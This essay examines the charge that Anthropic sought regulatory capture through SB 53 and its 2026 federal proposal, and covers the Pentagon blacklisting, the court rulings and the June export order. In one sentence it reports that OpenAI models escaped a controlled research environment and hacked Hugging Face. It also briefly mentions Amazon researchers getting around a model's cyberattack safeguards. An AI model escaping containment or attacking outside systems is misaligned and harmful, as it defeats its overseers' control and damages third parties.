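In the strongest version of Sacks's case, the company has a reason to frighten voters and legislators, because they won't demand costly rules for a technology they consider ordinary. Clark wrote in his essay that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things." The company also hires former officials who know how to write the rules. Exemptions for startups make the first law easy to pass, and later laws can narrow those exemptions. The text of SB 53 supports this worry, because the legislature found in it that models from smaller companies might also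 become dangerous and require further legislation. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for more detailed disclosures and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

### How well the charge fits SB 53

The cost argument is weak when applied to SB 53 because the law puts its main burdens on companies that can easily afford them. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the $5 million in the example would be 1% of revenue. A startup that adapts another company's model also appears to fall outside the law, since the definition of a developer depends on how much computing power the company itself uses.

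The legislative history of SB 53 also counts against the accusation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They made these changes to answer opponents, including technology trade groups. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after its last amendments, and Amodei said the company had proposed an early version of the startup exemption. Anthropic had also criticized the technical mandates in SB 1047, which a company seeking the highest possible barrier to entry would have welcomed.

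SB 53 applies to Anthropic but doesn't constrain it very tightly. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation was about 75 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in October 2025, when it was running at $7 billion a year. A developer can also rewrite its safety plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

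Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and other leading labs already followed. Compliance would therefore require little extra work from Anthropic, and any added burden would fall on large competitors that published less. Anthropic said it supported the law because competing labs would otherwise be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure. That is a sensible safety argument, but a company that disliked being undercut by less careful competitors would also make it.

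The word "fear-mongering" implies that the fears are exaggerated or insincere. In 2016, years before Anthropic existed, Clark and Amodei were already writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, so they didn't invent the concern to protect the company. Later events also made some of their warnings look less far-fetched. Kahn reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had no reason to stage an incident that helped Anthropic's argument.

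The point about former officials fits SB 53 poorly because Anthropic's best-known hires came from the federal government, and SB 53 was a state bill sponsored by three advocacy groups. Those groups, Wiener and Newsom's experts all did more to create the bill than Anthropic, which endorsed it in the final week. Sacks's phrase "principally responsible" was too strong, though Anthropic did play a growing part in state regulation. In June 2026, Amodei credited the company with "helping to pass" SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

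Anthropic's strategy failed to win favor in Washington. Companies that capture a regulator normally get friendly treatment from it, but the president's AI adviser publicly attacked Anthropic, and the federal government then took two actions against it in 2026. Anthropic's positions on regulation were only one cause of the bad relationship. The failure also doesn't prove that the company had good intentions, because a company can try to capture a regulator and fail, or target state governments and future administrations instead.

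None of this settles why Anthropic wanted the law. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar problem in 1983 using bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more on Sundays. Anthropic could be both, since its leaders may sincerely fear the technology and also profit from rules that reward caution. Cases in which safety and profit conflict would be better evidence of motive. SB 53 isn't a good test because Anthropic gave up so little under it.

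### From disclosure to mandatory testing

Anthropic asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published on June 10, 2026. He argued that transparency laws had been right when the risks were uncertain but were no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments and companies. He compared frontier AI to airplanes and called for rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous one.

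Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the federal government.

| | SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic's federal proposal (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing line | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Size of company | Full duties above $500 million in revenue | Above $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
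| Smaller companies above the computing line | Basic disclosures and incident reports | Exempt |
| Outside evaluation | Developer describes how it uses outside evaluators | Mandatory |
| Power to stop a release | None | Several options, including through the courts |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations |

Some of this is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Smaller companies would be exempt, and Anthropic could face larger fines than under SB 53. Anthropic also opposed letting federal law override state AI laws unless Congress passed a strict federal regime, and even then it wanted the override to be narrow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, specified the override of state law much more fully than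 the testing methods and institutions the plan would need. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would do better with OpenAI's approach.

Other parts of the proposal strengthen Sacks's case. Unlike a disclosure rule, an approval process can delay competitors, and companies with experienced safety teams would handle it best. The proposal could also favor closed models, which run on the developer's own servers, over open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In extreme cases the government could order a developer to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic can shut off access to Claude, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that Amodei's proposals were also a "strategic instrument" for building Anthropic's credibility and strengthening its position in the industry.

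The administration used an export order to restrict Anthropic's newest models that same month, without the testing system Amodei had asked for. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* discussed his essay alongside that order.

### Sacks's later criticisms

By July 2026 Sacks was co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, and he turned his attention to open models. American companies were building products on free Chinese models. The coding startup Cursor, for example, had used Kimi K2.5. Critics accused the Chinese labs of training their models on stolen American work. Sacks called this unproven, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), and argued that treating the models as tainted would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have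 the competition."

This version of the charge is stronger than the one about SB 53. Cheap open models compete directly with Claude, and startups that use them would lose if the government discouraged it. Anthropic's interest here resembles its interest in chip controls. But its June proposal would do little to remove this competition, because a Chinese lab below both the revenue and spending thresholds would be exempt.

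In August the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the regulatory capture charge. Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tried "very hard" to write proposals that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and that he wanted rules that left room for open models. Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI," after the offices that issue driver's licenses, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China moved ahead. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, but conceded that large chains probably comply more easily than small ones. The comparison is limited because restaurants don't need a government test of each new dish.

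Sacks made a different argument in September, when the labs were discussing a slowdown in AI development. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Instead of government approval, he preferred product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

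Conservative outlets took up the theme. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented the challenge as proof that the labs didn't need Washington's permission. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the labs of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they could "form a cartel." From the left, Jacobin made almost the opposite criticism to Sacks's, that Anthropic was too close to the government's security establishment.

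Sacks was right that a lab can slow down by itself. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A longer pause is harder, because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue, and competitors who agree to stop together may break antitrust law. Sacks's preference for liability is also compatible with Anthropic's proposal, which would leave companies open to lawsuits under state law even if they had followed every federal rule, whereas an incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for immunity in exchange for compliance.

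On October 17, 2026, Sacks criticized what he called an "Anthropic-written safety bill" circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his warning that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

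The line matters because many startups can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. At $2 per chip per hour, 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $14 million, and 10²⁶ about $140 million. If the bill keeps the revenue and spending lines from Anthropic's June proposal, those startups would still be exempt until they became large companies. If it drops them, Sacks's original complaint about startups would fit this bill much better than it fitted SB 53.

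## The Pentagon blacklisting and the export order of 2026

Sacks's posts had no legal force, but in 2026 the government twice used its legal powers against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon excluded Claude from defense work, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models.

### How the contract talks failed

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest public history of the talks. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

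According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. It also told officials that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would rule out little of that surveillance.

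Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. On January 9, 2026, he ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language, so the demand did not single out Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would probably see it as giving the company a veto.

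Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

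Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

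The direct financial loss was small. The Congressional Research Service compared the Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order. The greater danger was that companies with defense contracts would stop buying Claude, and early reports suggested that some had.

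### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
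| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Court refuses to suspend the designation, April 8 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's instruction to contractors. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused section 3252. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, but that officials wanted to make a public example of this one. She cited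 Michael's March 4 email as evidence that they did not really fear sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

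The majority's legal argument depended on the word "manipulate," which the judges took to mean skillful control. Under that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk even if it has no bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch," but the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic would decide how those behaved. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

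Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate," which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, made a similar objection on behalf of contractors. The concern is serious because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's definition doesn't clearly separate Anthropic from the others.

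The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on motive. A rejected contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop as well or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Government lawyers soon retreated from that instruction. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records their statement to the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

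On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

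### The June export order

Relations with the rest of the government had begun to recover by April. Anthropic had just given selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity, and several agencies wanted it too. On April 17 Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive." One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*).

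The next crisis came two months later, over Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told senior officials about this on June 11, and the Commerce Department issued an export order the next evening. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the order covered foreigners abroad and noncitizens in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone.

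The two sides disagreed about almost everything that led to the order. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Officials also told Axios (*They screwed us*) that Anthropic had ignored a recent executive order on cybersecurity. They said they had already threatened export controls once, after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

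People close to Anthropic said the company had explicit government approval to release Fable and never refused to resolve the problem. They said it had ended the earlier Mythos access involving a global telecom company without any threat of controls. On the day of the order, the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Amodei argued the flaw was narrow. More than 100 cybersecurity experts later supported the company in an open letter, saying other models already offered the same capabilities.

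These accounts partly overlap. Amodei could have offered to work on the flaw while refusing to take Fable off the market, and officials could have heard that as a refusal to cooperate. Kahn judged that Anthropic was probably right about the technical risk but made a poor political decision. Bessent told Amodei during the calls that he was making "a bad decision."

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the order also undermined the administration's own AI Action Plan, which aimed to spread American AI abroad, because foreign governments had just seen Washington shut off a product they relied on. Kerry was acting commerce secretary under Obama, but Dean Ball, who had served in the Trump administration, also criticized the order, calling it "simply cartoonish."

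Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck took over the talks from Amodei. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on June 26 and lifted those on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI meanwhile held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

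### Lobbyists, hires and donations

After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a Republican-leaning lobbying firm known for its access to Trump's circle. Anthropic's in-house team included Mary Croghan, who had worked in the Office of Cabinet Affairs in Trump's first term, and Anthony Cimino, a former Republican congressional aide who became head of federal affairs. Heck had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. Kahn also counted Chris Liddell among the policy hires, but Liddell is a member of Anthropic's board.

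The most senior appointment went to a Democrat, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became the company's first chief global affairs officer in August. He had worked in Obama's White House, served on the California Supreme Court and sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported that the company wanted a consensus builder. Cuéllar's friend Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, expected him to be open-minded toward the administration. Cuéllar had also co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, which won't reassure people who share Sacks's view of that law.

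Anthropic also increased its lobbying, spending $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the same six months, Microsoft about $5 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter alone. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

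Anthropic made two donations totaling $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC with similar aims (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Leading the Future, a network whose funders include an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, was on the opposing side. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center criticized both camps in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It counted more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors, and argued that such spending lets a very small group shape the rules for its own products.

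The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him in a Democratic congressional primary, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost the primary in June.

The November elections went better for Anthropic's side. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But the super PACs' money may have had little effect on the results, since The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

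Anthropic was also preparing for the next president. In the fall it advertised for someone to run a "presidential engagement program," which would teach 2028 candidates from both parties about AI policy. The same person would manage the company's political funding. In *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026), Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability said he had not seen such a formal program before and saw it as an attempt to shape or prevent regulation. Anthropic has mostly asked for more regulation, so "shape" seems more accurate, but it's still unusual for one office to handle both education and political funding.

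### The advisory council during the disputes

No public record seems to show a member of the advisory council signing a court brief, testifying or mediating in either dispute. The D.C. Circuit's list of outside supporters names former defense secretary Leon Panetta, who isn't on the council. It also includes former national security officials, former service secretaries and retired military officers, but only as groups, so a council member could have signed one of those briefs. Accounts of the June negotiations name Anthropic's own executives and technical staff.

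Council members may have made private calls, and some had good reason to stay out of public view because they held other defense-related posts. But their contacts did not protect the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which two members had led, sent Anthropic stop-work orders within days of Trump's announcement.

### Competing explanations

In a message to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise," and because it supported regulation and had kept to its limits on military use. He later apologized for the tone. Kahn thought Amodei's explanation was likely correct, and noted that OpenAI president Greg Brockman had become the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg tried both donations and flattery and still faced the government's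 antitrust suit.

Administration officials blamed the disputes on how Anthropic dealt with them. That explanation fits the events of June better than those of February. In June the company publicly dismissed Amazon's findings and chose an outside expert whose profile picture showed her in a hat supporting Democrats, which Trump's allies quickly noticed. During the Pentagon talks, Amodei's emails were respectful, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Michael did complain about Anthropic's statements to the press, but Hegseth had also discussed the dispute publicly.

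The disagreement over military use was real and best explains why Anthropic lost the contract. Hegseth wanted the same clause from every AI supplier, and more tact would not have removed Anthropic's two exceptions. But the disagreement can't explain the scale of the response, which political hostility explains better. The Pentagon could have ended the agreement and bought from OpenAI without a government-wide ban or an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor.

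Anthropic kept its access to the White House despite the hostility. On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, Amodei met Trump there with other AI executives and signed an accord on self-regulation.
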